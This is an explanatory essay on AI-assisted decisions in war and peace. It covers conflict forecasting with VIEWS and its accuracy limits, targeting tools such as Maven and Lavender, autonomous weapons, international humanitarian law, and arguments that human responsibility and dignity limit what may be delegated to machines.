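# Human responsibility and human dignity as limits on AI-assisted decisions in international security

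## How AI enters decisions about war and peace

Governments, armed forces and international organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) in decisions about armed conflict. It helps them forecast where violence will break out or worsen, find and rank targets, and guide weapons. An AI-assisted decision is one that a person or institution makes relying on the output of such a system. Two ideas recur in the debate over how far this reliance may go. The first is that people must stay responsible for decisions about force, however good the machine's predictions become. The second is that human dignity, the equal worth of every person, rules out handing some decisions to a machine. Most of the debate has been about weapons, but both ideas are also relevant to forecasting, aid and diplomacy.

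### Three uses

UN agency staff can consult the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University, to see where violence may grow. Every month it produces new forecasts for up to three years ahead. ReliefWeb's *AI model warns of deadliest conflict zones in 2026* (2025) lists forecasts for 2026 of about 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Palestine and Israel, and 4,300 in Sudan, where the projection had more than doubled within a month. VIEWS also estimates the probability that deaths will pass set thresholds. According to PRIO, it does this for whole countries and, in Africa and the Middle East, also for squares of 55 by 55 kilometres. Håvard Hegre, who leads the team, calls the figures best estimates, not certainties.

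Even the people who make conflict forecasts mostly don't know how desk officers use them. PRIO's *VIEWS-PIN* (2026), an annual report to a UN fund, records over 5,500 downloads from the UN's humanitarian data platform in 2025 and names the British, German and Canadian governments among the users. But the subject is politically sensitive, and users rarely tell the VIEWS team what part a forecast played in any decision.

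The second use is targeting. The US military's main AI platform for intelligence and targeting is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other feeds on one map. US Central Command had 179 such feeds in 2024. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. When the user selects one, an algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or missiles that could reach it. The user compares these options by time, distance and fuel, then orders the strike from the same screen. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can also have the system list targets by type, such as radar stations or senior officers, and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, it can process the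 damage assessments and produce a new list within minutes.

CSIS credits the Maven software with helping the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, which began in February 2026. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautioned in March that the extent of Maven's use was unclear. By May, Klare could cite senior officials who said that the Pentagon had relied on it to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons. But much of the public record comes from officials, company documents and staged demonstrations, which reveal less about how tired people use the software at speed than about what it can do.

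Some target lists contain people. Lavender, a system of the Israel Defense Forces, gives individuals a risk score based on factors such as their calling patterns, social media connections and how often they move house, and flags those with the highest scores for possible lethal action. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) give this description in *Stop Saying "AI"* and note that nearly all public knowledge of Lavender rests on journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.

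The third use is in autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Such weapons have existed for decades, as Wood and colleagues point out, and not all of them use AI. A long-standing example is the Israeli Harpy, a munition that homes in on enemy radar. Autonomous weapons attack when their sensors detect something that fits a preset target description, so the person who launches one may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish outlet Anews explains. Newer models add image recognition. Ukrainian firms sell modules that take over the last stretch of a drone's flight if jamming cuts the link to its pilot.

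### The four parts of a decision

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay 2020) divides a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Data are information about the world. Prediction, in the paper's statistical sense, means filling in missing information from available data, so it covers recognising a tank in a photograph as well as estimating next year's deaths. Judgment means deciding what is valuable and what to do about the prediction, including which goals to pursue, which harms to accept and whose rights to respect. Action carries out the choice, and its results become new data. In real organisations the four overlap and feed back into one another, but separating them helps in comparing uses of AI because it shows which parts of a decision each use involves.

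| | Conflict forecast (VIEWS) | Ranked target list (Maven) | Autonomous weapon (Harpy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Data** | People code reports of violence; software adds economic, climate and political data | Software merges feeds from many sensors | The weapon's own sensors |
| **Prediction** | Machine estimates deaths and probabilities | Machine labels objects; analysts check the labels | Machine matches a signal to a target description |
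| **Judgment** | People, after reading the forecast | People, though the ranking has done part of it | People, before launch |
| **Action** | People and institutions | A person orders the strike | Machine |

The machine's part in the row on judgment is easy to miss. A list of objects that are probably missile batteries is a prediction, but ranking them by strategic importance also requires someone to judge what importance means, such as the threat to one's own troops or the effect on the enemy's command. The officer at the screen may never see that judgment. Forecasts involve a milder form of it, since a system that counts expected battle deaths directs attention to those deaths rather than to hunger or displacement.

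When people use autonomous weapons, they make the judgment about what to attack earlier. Goldfarb and Lindsay observe that if people can define the conditions for an action precisely in advance, a single judgment can cover a great many cases and a machine can apply it. For example, a commander might decide that any radar of a certain type, in a certain area, during certain hours, is a target. The same approach can be used outside weapons. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization is working with the VIEWS team on a fund for food crises, not yet open, in which conflict forecasts would feed automatically into decisions about paying out. Hegre, writing in the yearbook of CIDOB, a Barcelona institute (2025), compares such schemes to insurance that pays as soon as a destructive event occurs, without waiting for an exact count of the losses. If the fund opens, an official will have decided beforehand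 what level of danger justifies what sum, and there may be no decision left for anyone to make on the day of a payment.

Separating the decision into steps also helps to locate mistakes. On 28 February 2026 a US cruise missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed over 170 people, most of them children. According to a preliminary military assessment reported by Klare, US intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long been a school. If that is right, the failure began with the data, and ranking targets better would not have prevented it. It remains unclear whether AI played any part in the strike, though officials told the *New York Times* that human error was the more likely cause.

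### Why decision support and autonomous weapons raise different questions

VIEWS and Maven are decision-support systems, meaning software that ranks, predicts or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. That person may not really be deciding. People tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should make them doubt it (automation bias), and the way a screen presents options can steer their choice. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) recounts the journalist Katrina Manson's description of an army targeter who formally made each decision but found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged the targets.

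An autonomous weapon has no operator at a screen who could be misled, so the difficulty is whether the commander could judge well enough beforehand how the weapon would behave in that place and who might walk into it. Wood and colleagues conclude that weapons with narrow autonomy mostly raise worries about reliability, predictability and the risk of hitting the wrong thing, while systems that recommend targets carry a separate danger, that people will leave it to them to choose who lives and who dies. They are right that including a human in the process does not guarantee that a human makes the decision, which the usual alarm about "killer robots" obscures. But their list of worries about autonomous weapons is incomplete if some decisions are wrong to hand over however reliable the weapon is, as many opponents of these weapons believe.

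The two can also be hard to tell apart in practice. A drone with a last-stretch module is remotely piloted until jamming starts, then operates as an autonomous weapon. When an officer has only a few seconds per target, the decision is formally human but differs little from an automatic one. Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, therefore look beyond whether a human is formally "in the loop" and ask whether that person can understand what the system is doing, monitor it, step in when something goes wrong, and bear responsibility for the outcome.

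### Responsibility, accountability and dignity

A person or body is responsible for a decision when the decision and its results are rightly attributed to them. We usually hold someone responsible for a harm only if they had some control over what happened and knew, or should have known, what they were doing. When a machine causes harm and nobody meets those conditions, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

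Accountability is the duty to explain a decision to others who can judge it and impose consequences, such as a court, a parliament or a superior officer. It often goes together with responsibility, but not always. An officer may be responsible for a reckless strike that no one investigates, while a minister may have to account to parliament for an operation she knew nothing about.

Responsibility means answering for something already done, but it also includes duties before anything has happened, such as testing the software, keeping the maps up to date and refusing to launch when in doubt. In the Minab case, an inquiry can ask who should answer for the deaths, and also whose job it was, months or years earlier, to record that the building had become a school. The earlier duties matter more for preventing harm, though arguments about AI tend to be about blame after the event. These duties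 fall on many people who never see a target list, including engineers, buyers and trainers.

Human dignity is the equal worth of every person, which others must respect whatever the benefit of not doing so. Dignity differs from welfare in this respect. If harm to a person is merely weighed against benefits, a large enough benefit can outweigh it, whereas dignity is supposed to limit what anyone may do to a person for the sake of a benefit. Philosophers disagree about where this worth comes from and what it forbids, but it supports an objection that greater accuracy would not answer. If a system like Lavender made fewer mistakes than human analysts, people who had objected to its errors should welcome it, but those who objected that a score built from phone records is no way to decide whether a human being may die would have no reason to change their minds.

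### Three rules of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how parties may fight an armed conflict, already applies to all of these systems. Three of its rules matter most for AI, and the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions gives their standard wording.

- **Distinction**: attackers must tell civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military ones, and may direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.
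- **Proportionality**: attackers must not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions**: those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and to spare civilians, and must call the attack off if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive.

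Each rule mixes prediction with judgment. Software may estimate how many civilians are in a building, but it could not find in the data what counts as "excessive" or "feasible". The duty to call off an attack presents a more practical problem, because someone or something must still be able to notice after launch that the facts have changed. Anews reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes these rules, warns that autonomous weapons make compliance harder because their effects are hard to predict and limit.

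### The two claims

The responsibility claim holds that people may delegate prediction to a machine but not responsibility. Because a machine cannot answer for a decision, the claim requires people to arrange their use of it so that some person can. The dignity claim holds that respect for persons forbids some delegations even when they work well. It concerns the person affected by a decision rather than the person who makes it, so a case can satisfy one claim and fail the other. A commander who launches a thoroughly tested weapon against human targets, understands what it will do and accepts the consequences has arguably met the demand for responsibility, but the attack may still violate the dignity of the people the weapon selects by sensor.

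Support for the two claims is broad. The Kroc Institute, a centre for peace studies at the University of Notre Dame, says that more than 120 countries, the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC and over 250 civil society organisations want a treaty on autonomous weapons that would preserve "meaningful human control". The phrase roughly means that a system's action follows human reasons and can be traced to a person who understood it. Human Rights Watch includes dignity among the rights that such weapons threaten. Some scholars support part of the responsibility claim on more practical grounds. Brenner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, expects AI to improve short-term political forecasting but holds that no one can rely on it for judgment. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argue that human judgment becomes more important in war as AI makes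 prediction easier.

Hardly any government explicitly rejects human responsibility, but governments differ over what it requires of them. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, major military powers, reportedly including the United States and Russia, opposed an immediate start to negotiations on binding rules, and some governments consider existing law sufficient. A government can oppose a treaty and still accept human responsibility, however, and the US military maintains that commanders always make the final decision. Scholars disagree more deeply. Wood and colleagues cite Fritz's defence of deferring to decision-support systems under certain conditions, and Schmitt's replies to some of the standard worries about autonomous weapons. They themselves object to arguments against "AI" in general, which fail to distinguish a maintenance scheduler from a missile.

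Public opinion does not fully match either camp. In January 2026, Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI that varied in how lethal and how automated they were. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. Yet people who rejected machine decisions over life and death on principle generally did not reject the other uses, and the best predictor of support was whether someone thought AI beneficial in general. These results cannot establish whether the two claims are true, but they suggest that most people who object to a machine that kills on its own do not object to one that forecasts a war.

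## How well AI predicts armed conflict

Current systems are good at predicting that a war will continue and roughly where the fighting will be, but much worse at predicting when a new war will start. Hegre writes in his CIDOB article that outbreaks are very hard to predict, but that a conflict's further course is much easier to predict once it has lasted two months. Published scores mostly support him, though war is so rare that a useless forecast can score very well.

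### How a forecast is made

Forecasters begin by choosing a unit, the place and period that each prediction covers. Older studies of war between states often used pairs of countries in a given year. VIEWS uses the country-month (Mali in March, for example) and the grid-month, a 55-kilometre square in one month. Small units are more useful to an aid agency deciding where to put a warehouse, but a smaller share of them contain violence for a model to learn from. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition among forecasting teams that used data in which 87% of country-months and 99% of grid-months had no deaths from conflict.

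Forecasters must also define what they are predicting. The competition, like PRIO's published death tolls for 2026, covered "state-based" conflict, in which at least one side is a government. Massacres of unarmed civilians and fights between militias are not counted. The figures come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, whose staff read news stories, reports and local sources and enter a best estimate of the deaths in each event.

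The VIEWS team gave competitors about 100 variables for each type of unit, with records going back to 1990. The variables describe past violence in and around a place, its population, natural resources, climate and vegetation, and to some extent its economy. Because recent data always arrive late, teams forecasting July 2024 to June 2025 could use only data up to April 2024, so they had to predict three to fourteen months ahead.

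A model learns by matching what a place looked like in one month with what happened there some months later. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the competing models, built at the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich. It uses decision trees, which sort cases by applying a series of tests to the inputs. One set of trees estimates the probability that anyone will die from violence in a given square that month. Another set, trained only on months with deaths, estimates how many people would die if there were violence. The software then produces 1,000 possible outcomes for the square. If the probability of violence is 3%, about 30 of these are death tolls from the second set of trees and the rest are zeros.

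The output is therefore a range of possible death tolls with a probability for each. Many older systems gave only a single number, which can hide differences that matter to users. A 60% chance of two deaths and a 1% chance of 120 deaths both average 1.2 deaths, but an aid agency would prepare for them very differently. The national totals that PRIO published for 2026 are averages of this kind.

Finally, the forecasters wait and compare the forecast with what happened. They want it to be calibrated: if a model gives ten places a 30% chance of at least 100 deaths, about three of them should turn out that way. They also want it to be sharp, meaning that it concentrates on a narrow range of outcomes. The competition's main measure, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), rewards both:

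CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx

Here y is the number of people who died, F(x) is the probability the forecast gave to x deaths or fewer, and 1[x ≥ y] equals 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. If a forecast is a single number, the CRPS is the distance between that number and y.

Suppose a square has a 1% chance of a battle that kills ten people, and nobody could know more than that. A forecaster who states exactly these odds will average a CRPS of 0.099, where lower is better, compared with 0.100 for one who always predicts zero deaths. The best possible forecast is only 1% better, so small gaps between scores are normal in this field and do not prove that the models are equally good.

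### Results against simple rules

AI forecasts are most usefully compared with simple rules that need no AI. One always predicts zero deaths, and another repeats the last known death toll. A third, which the VIEWS team calls "conflictology", treats a place's monthly death tolls from the past twelve months as the range of possible tolls for each coming month.

These rules are hard to beat. In an earlier VIEWS competition, teams predicted changes in the number of deaths, and Hegre and colleagues report that most models did worse than a rule that always predicted no change. According to PRIO's *The Results of a Prediction Competition*, researchers had become much better at predicting that a conflict, or peace, would continue, but even sophisticated models still failed to predict when tensions would intensify, or when fighting would spread to a distant region or die down.

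The later competition drew 13 teams. In February 2025, partway through the forecast year, PRIO announced that conflictology was leading the rankings for both countries and squares. The Munich models were the next strongest for squares. Mittermaier and colleagues have since reported that VIEWS ranked the Munich models first among all contributions for squares, though ranking first among the entrants does not by itself mean that they overtook conflictology.

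Results are more favourable to AI in tests on earlier years, for which the teams made forecasts using only data available beforehand. The table gives the main Munich model's average CRPS for Africa and the Middle East. The last column shows its lead over that year's best simple rule.

| Year | Munich model | Best simple rule | Always zero | Lead over best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.1300 | 0.1443 | 0.1444 | 9.9% |
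| 2019 | 0.1010 | 0.1068 | 0.1154 | 5.4% |
| 2020 | 0.1180 | 0.1230 | 0.1319 | 4.1% |
| 2021 | 0.9246 | 0.9279 | 0.9398 | 0.4% |
| 2022 | 1.1274 | 1.1311 | 1.1375 | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 0.2147 | 0.2234 | 0.2236 | 3.9% |

The model scored best every year, but its lead almost vanished in 2021 and 2022, when a good warning would have been most useful. In those years, a few squares had enormous death tolls that neither the model nor the simple rules came close to predicting. A simulation by Mittermaier and colleagues suggested that such small gaps in score can reflect sizeable differences in quality, as the example of the ten deaths would suggest. The model's advantage was clear in countries that had some violence in a given year, but in peaceful countries it did worse than the simple rules because it always assigns violence some probability.

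The results above are for one competitor. VIEWS also has its own forecasting system, which PRIO (2025) reports correctly named seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. These scores are less impressive than they sound because big wars tend to last for years. Repeating the previous year's list would also get several countries right, and PRIO doesn't give that comparison. PRIO also says the system tends to err on the conservative side. In December 2025, it forecast 28,300 deaths in Ukraine for 2026, although 59,600 had already been recorded for 2025. The forecast is an average, lowered by the possibility that the war ends, so the actual number could easily be much higher or lower.

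The VIEWS forecast can resemble a blurred map of past violence. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) reports that along the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023, VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in 19 map squares, but only seven squares exceeded that number. ShapeFinder, a rival method that looks for similar sequences of violence in the past, predicted eight such squares. A single case from a paper comparing VIEWS with a rival is weak evidence, but the Munich team saw the same kind of error in its own model, where many false alarms were in squares close to active fighting. The Munich model also missed serious violence in a part of Cameroon near the Nigerian border, where more than 99% of its simulated outcomes were zero.

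### What "accuracy" means

Researchers used neural networks to predict disputes between states long before the current wave of AI. *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict* (Beck, King and Zeng, 2000) argued that these networks could forecast disputes better than standard statistical methods because the causes of war work in combination. *Untangling Neural Nets* (De Marchi, Gelpi and Grynaviski, 2004) repeated the comparison with a more complete version of the standard method and found that the networks had no substantial advantage.

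Tshilidzi Marwala, now rector of the United Nations University, worked on the same problem in those years and takes a more positive view of the results. He writes in *Can Deep Learning Predict War, and Should It?* that the early networks achieved accuracies "exceeding 75%" and that the best were multi-layer perceptrons, a basic design in which layers of simple units pass weighted signals forward. He does not name a study, and he does not say how common disputes were in the test data or how many errors were missed disputes rather than false alarms. Without this information, readers cannot tell whether the 75% figure reflects a very good model or a nearly useless one.

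Suppose a model covers 1,000 country-months, in which ten wars break out. It predicts eight of them and gives false alarms in about 50 (5%) of the other 990.

| | War breaks out | No war breaks out | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model warns** | 8 | 50 | 58 |
| **Model does not warn** | 2 | 940 | 942 |
| **Total** | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct, here 948 out of 1,000, or about 95%. But only 8 of the 58 warnings are right, or about 14%. Always answering "no war" would be 99% accurate but would miss every war.

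The model in the table is still much more useful than that person. Before consulting it, an official would put the chance of an outbreak in any given country-month at 1%. A warning raises this to 14%, and the absence of one lowers it to about 0.2%. Whether 14% is enough to act on depends on the likely consequences of acting and the risks of waiting. It would be a mistake to conclude from "95% accurate" that a warning is 95% likely to be right.

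If a model with Marwala's 75% accuracy catches three-quarters of outbreaks and gives false alarms in a quarter of peaceful months, it would catch seven or eight wars in the same 1,000 country-months and raise nearly 250 false alarms. About 3% of its warnings would be right. If the same model, with the same accuracy, were tested on a sample containing equal numbers of wars and peaceful months, three-quarters of its warnings would be right. Researchers sometimes build balanced samples so that a model has enough wars to learn from. Results from these samples are a poor guide to how often a warning will be right in the real world, where peace is far more common.

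Marwala also suggests that a model with 80% accuracy could guide preventive diplomacy, while one with 95% might influence military strategy and financial markets. He is partly warning about the power that good predictions would bring, but that influence is also a reason to worry about bad ones. The model in the table is 95% accurate, but a general who treated its warnings as proof of a coming attack would be wrong about six times in seven.

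Conflict forecasters know this problem and mostly avoid plain accuracy. They report precision, the share of warnings that are right, and recall, the share of outbreaks that the model predicts. In the example, these are 14% and 80%. Making a model more cautious usually raises precision and lowers recall. The Munich team therefore tuned the first step of its model on a measure that combines the two and gives no credit for correctly predicting that no conflict will break out.

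### Why forecasts go wrong

Rarity also makes a model harder to build. Fewer than 0.4% of the grid-months from 1990 to 2017 contained any violence, so a model has few examples from which to learn how the causes of war combine. The pattern it learns best is that violence tends to happen where it has happened before. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) describes HydraNet, a neural network that uses only the location and timing of past violence. On a measure that summarises precision at different levels of recall, HydraNet did better than the 2020 version of VIEWS, which also had political and economic data. But a method that depends on past violence has little data to use in a country that has been at peace for decades.

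Slow-moving factors such as poverty and political institutions can show which peaceful countries are at risk, but they are little help in predicting when war will start because they hardly change from month to month. Hegre writes in a CIDOB article that Ethiopia was at the top of his team's list of countries that could be at war long before fighting broke out in its Tigray region. The list dates from 2013, and the war began in late 2020. A foreign minister relying on the list would have needed to stay on alert for seven years.

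Much of the data is also poor. Records of violence depend heavily on journalists, who cannot reach every place and do not find every killing newsworthy. Governments sometimes misreport economic figures, and regional statistics often arrive too late to use. If killings in a remote district go unreported, a model will learn that the district is peaceful. If it does predict violence there, evaluators may count a correct prediction as a false alarm because they rely on the same records. Money and software also limit forecasting. PRIO reports that the VIEWS database has proved extremely hard to maintain, and that the team cannot extend its square-by-square forecasts to the whole world without extensive rewriting.

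AI may help collect some of the data that forecasters need. Hegre describes a pilot project in which a language model sorts reports of violence for the Uppsala database and a person is consulted on the cases that are hard to classify. Satellite images can reveal fires and demolished buildings well before the news does. But neither would show forecasters what leaders say to each other in private, and no public dataset records when a leader decides to stop negotiating. Hegre sees war as often the result of long, hidden bargaining that suddenly turns into extreme violence.

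Forecasts can also fail when conditions change. In 2019 and 2020, a rule that repeated the last available figures scored about 25% worse than always predicting zero. For 2023, its CRPS was 9.75, more than 40 times the score for always predicting zero. The rule was using figures from October 2022, when the war in Tigray was extremely deadly, and it probably failed because that war ended with a ceasefire in November. More complex models can fail in similar ways if they overfit, meaning that they learn the quirks of past wars too closely, and nobody can test them on a change in world politics before it happens. UNU's *Preventing War Requires Smarter Tools and Stronger Governance*, also by Marwala, points out that a model that worked in one period or region may not work in another.

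A pattern can also be useful for prediction without revealing a cause. Marwala's example is a model that forecasts conflict from rising commodity prices, a shrinking economy and growing polarisation online. The forecast may be good as long as these conditions accompany war. But a government that wants to prevent the war needs to know whether subsidising bread would help, which the model cannot show. Past violence likewise predicts future violence partly because it reflects grievances and weak institutions that nobody has measured, and these may remain after the fighting ends.

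The hardest limit to measure is reflexivity, the way a forecast can change the events it predicts. A warning might bring in mediators who prevent the war, making the forecast look wrong. It might also lead investors to pull out or neighbouring armies to mobilise, and so help cause the war. UNU notes that warnings can stigmatise countries and justify intervention, so even a wrong one can do political damage.

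In the earlier example, if diplomats act on the 58 warnings and prevent four of the eight wars that the model correctly predicted, only four of the warnings will appear to be right. The model's measured precision will then fall from 14% to about 7%, even though the model is as good as before and has helped to save many lives.

To correct for this, researchers would need to know who acted on which warning. PRIO's annual report shows that the VIEWS team rarely finds out. The effect is probably small for a war like the one in Ukraine, where another monthly estimate is unlikely to change much on the battlefield. It could be larger in fragile countries that few people are watching, where early warning is supposed to help most.

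### General-purpose AI models

Besides specialised models such as VIEWS and its competitors, the large language models behind chatbots can also make forecasts. They use news reports to answer questions such as whether a ceasefire will hold until the end of the month. Researchers test them on events that have not yet happened, because their training data may include the outcomes of past events.

Karger and colleagues (2024) built one such test, ForecastBench, which covers subjects from financial markets to armed conflict. In the first results, expert human forecasters did significantly better than the best language model. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the test, published an update in October 2025. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, had a Brier score of 0.081, and the best language model had a score of 0.101. The Brier score is the average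 squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The institute projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026 if the trend continued. Stronger models have come out since, so the gap may already have closed.

Systems built around language models have also done well against ordinary competitors. In the summer of 2025, one from the British company Mantic came eighth in a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, which included questions on politics and international affairs. It finished ahead of most of the several hundred people who took part. In Metaculus's separate contests between AI systems and teams of professional forecasters, the professionals were still ahead in mid-2025.

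These results may not apply well to outbreaks of war. Tournament organisers tend to ask about crises that are already in the news, so someone has noticed the danger before the model makes a forecast. A conflict warning system must also identify countries at risk that nobody is asking about. Outbreaks are also rare. If they occur in 1% of cases, a test with 200 questions about possible wars would contain about two, too few to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one. A good average score across questions about elections, share prices and ceasefires could also hide a poor record on the few questions where war did break out.

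Some ForecastBench questions are based on a database of conflict events, such as whether a country will see more battles than usual over the coming weeks. These are closer to what VIEWS does, but most concern changes in the level of existing violence. Language models may be better than older systems at noticing a change in a government's rhetoric or a report of troops moving towards a border. To show that this helps predict new wars, researchers would have to collect the models' forecasts for every country, month after month, and compare them with the same simple rules that many specialised models have failed to beat.

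## Why a forecast does not settle what to do

Suppose an official fully trusts the model in the earlier example, and it warns of war in a country where she has diplomats and aid workers. A warning from that model means a 14% chance of war. She can't decide from that probability alone whether to send a mediator, move troops, evacuate her staff or wait, and she would still have to choose among these options if better forecasting changed the probability.

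### What happens when prediction gets cheaper

Goldfarb and Lindsay explain this with an idea from economics. When bread gets cheaper, people eat more of it and want more butter. Similarly, as AI makes prediction easier, organisations make more predictions and need more of the good data and judgment that each one requires. AI has not made these easier to obtain, so *Prediction and Judgment* argues that they become more valuable. It also argues that both are often missing in war, because enemies hide and deceive, and allies, generals and ministers may not agree on what they are fighting for.

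The argument has an exception for judgments that people can make in advance, like the commander's order about which radars to attack. The earlier paper by Goldfarb and Lindsay gives a medical example. Some diagnoses lead to one clear treatment, so software could make the diagnosis and a doctor would have little to add. But the treatment of diabetes or depression depends on the patient, so someone has to decide how to treat each case. In an army, orders set in advance concentrate power at the top, while decisions that depend on the situation shift it to junior officers.

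The same paper sorts military tasks by how much data there is and how clear the goals are:

| | Plenty of data | Little data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines have the advantage (logistics, administration) | Automation is risky (a weapon hits the wrong target) |
| **Difficult judgments** | People and machines work together (intelligence, planning) | People have the advantage (strategy, command) |

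"Advantage" here is relative, so people may be bad at strategy and still have an advantage over machines. A task's place in the table can also depend on the case. Forecasting next month's deaths in a long war belongs on the left, and forecasting a new war on the right.

Goldfarb and Lindsay draw on the history of military technology, in which armies mechanised first movement and firepower, then the collection of information. Each time, the human work shifted to other tasks. Guided weapons let smaller forces hit precise targets, but those forces needed larger headquarters to choose them. With AI, Goldfarb and Lindsay expect more judgment to fall on people like the "strategic corporal", US Marine general Charles Krulak's term for a junior soldier whose choices on a street corner can have political consequences. The corporal will also have to judge whether the data behind a prediction are any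 good.

Goldfarb and Lindsay expect enemies to adapt as well. An enemy who can't beat the predictions can poison the data, spread disinformation or try to split an alliance over what it is fighting for. They therefore predict long, confusing and controversial wars, whereas others have predicted quick robotic ones.

This is a theory with historical illustrations, and nobody has tested it properly. It is also limited by the economic model behind it, in which Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb found that prediction and judgment complement each other only as long as judgment is not too difficult. This makes sense, because learning what is about to happen is of little use to someone who cannot work out how to respond.

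A bigger problem is that AI no longer supplies only predictions. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, a US military project in which language models draft operation plans and test them in simulated battles. A draft plan contains choices about which risks to run and whom to protect. Even if we call the plan a prediction of what a human planner would write, it gives the officer a recommendation. Defining AI as a prediction machine therefore can't settle whether machines can judge.

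### The sum behind a warning

The simplest way to turn a forecast into a decision is to compare expected losses. Let p be the probability of war, L the loss if it happens, C the cost of acting, and e the share of the loss that acting would avert. If the official does nothing, her expected loss is p × L. If she acts, she pays C and still faces the part of the loss that she could not avert, so her expected loss is C + p × (1 − e) × L. Acting is better when

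C + p × (1 − e) × L < p × L

which simplifies to

**p × e × L > C**

Suppose the loss from war is 100, and she measures costs on the same scale. Mediation is cheap but usually fails. A preventive strike on the other side's forces would probably avert most of the loss, but would itself do great harm. With invented numbers, a 14% warning gives these results:

| | Mediation | Preventive strike |
|---|---|---|
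| Cost of acting (C) | 1 | 40 |
| Share of loss averted (e) | 20% | 80% |
| Expected benefit (p × e × L) | 2.8 | 11.2 |
| Is the benefit greater than the cost? | Yes | No |
| Lowest p that would justify acting | 5% | 50% |

The forecast matters a good deal. Before the warning, when the chance of war was 1%, the expected benefit of mediation was only 0.2 and the official had no reason to choose it. But two governments with the same forecast can reach different decisions even if they disagree only about how bad the war would be. If another government rates the loss at 400, the expected benefit of a strike rises to 44.8 and the strike passes the test, although mediation still does better once costs are subtracted.

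Only some of the terms are predictions. The probability of war, p, is one. So is e, but it predicts the effect of intervening, which a conflict forecast does not supply. L and C combine predictions, such as how many people would die or flee, with value judgments, such as how to weigh a death against a lost home, or one's own soldiers against foreign civilians. AI might improve every factual estimate in the formula without changing those judgments.

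Most of the model's warnings are false alarms, so a government that struck on every one would mostly be starting wars. C, the harm done by a strike, has to include the harm from those wars.

The formula also leaves out the law on the use of force. The UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other, except in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorisation. Many governments think self-defence covers an attack that is about to happen. Far fewer would extend it to a forecast that war is likely at some point in the coming year.

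If the forecast rises to 90%, the strike has an expected benefit of 72 and a harm of 40, for a net gain of 32, while mediation gains only 17. Striking now has the higher expected value, but the law still forbids it. The ban rules out the strike before the options are compared. Adding a penalty of, say, 100 for striking to the formula would not have the same effect, because any government that rated the threatened loss highly enough could still strike. One good reason for such a ban is that governments eager to attack are poor judges of how dangerous their enemies are.

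Prediction still matters to the exception, because intelligence can help show whether an attack is about to happen. A strict consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, could say that a government certain of catastrophe should break the ban. But the ban would protect nobody if every government redid that calculation whenever it felt threatened. This argument is narrower than the papal claim that moral judgment is not calculation, because it requires only that some rules limit which options people may calculate about.

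### Three objections in one sentence

People who say that "AI cannot replace human judgment" may mean that AI judges badly, that it has no authority to decide, or that it cannot be held accountable for the result. Better AI weakens only the first of these objections.

Good judgment does not give anyone the authority to act. A retired general with a brilliant record has no right to order an air strike, because that right comes from an office, and the law attaches conditions to the office. The same would be true of an AI system, even if experienced diplomats and lawyers, looking back years later, preferred its advice to the decisions that ministers actually took. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those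 commitments concern who decides, so a higher test score for an AI system would not release a government from them.

A weakness of the objection about authority is that laws can change. A parliament can authorise software to release money for food aid when a forecast passes a set level, and few people would say this usurped anyone's power. Those who think no parliament could properly authorise software to kill on the same basis need a further argument, such as one from dignity.

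Making a system more accurate does not make it answerable either. After a wrongful strike, survivors may want an explanation, an apology or a trial. A system that makes half as many mistakes leads to fewer wrongful strikes, but it is no more able to answer for those that still happen.

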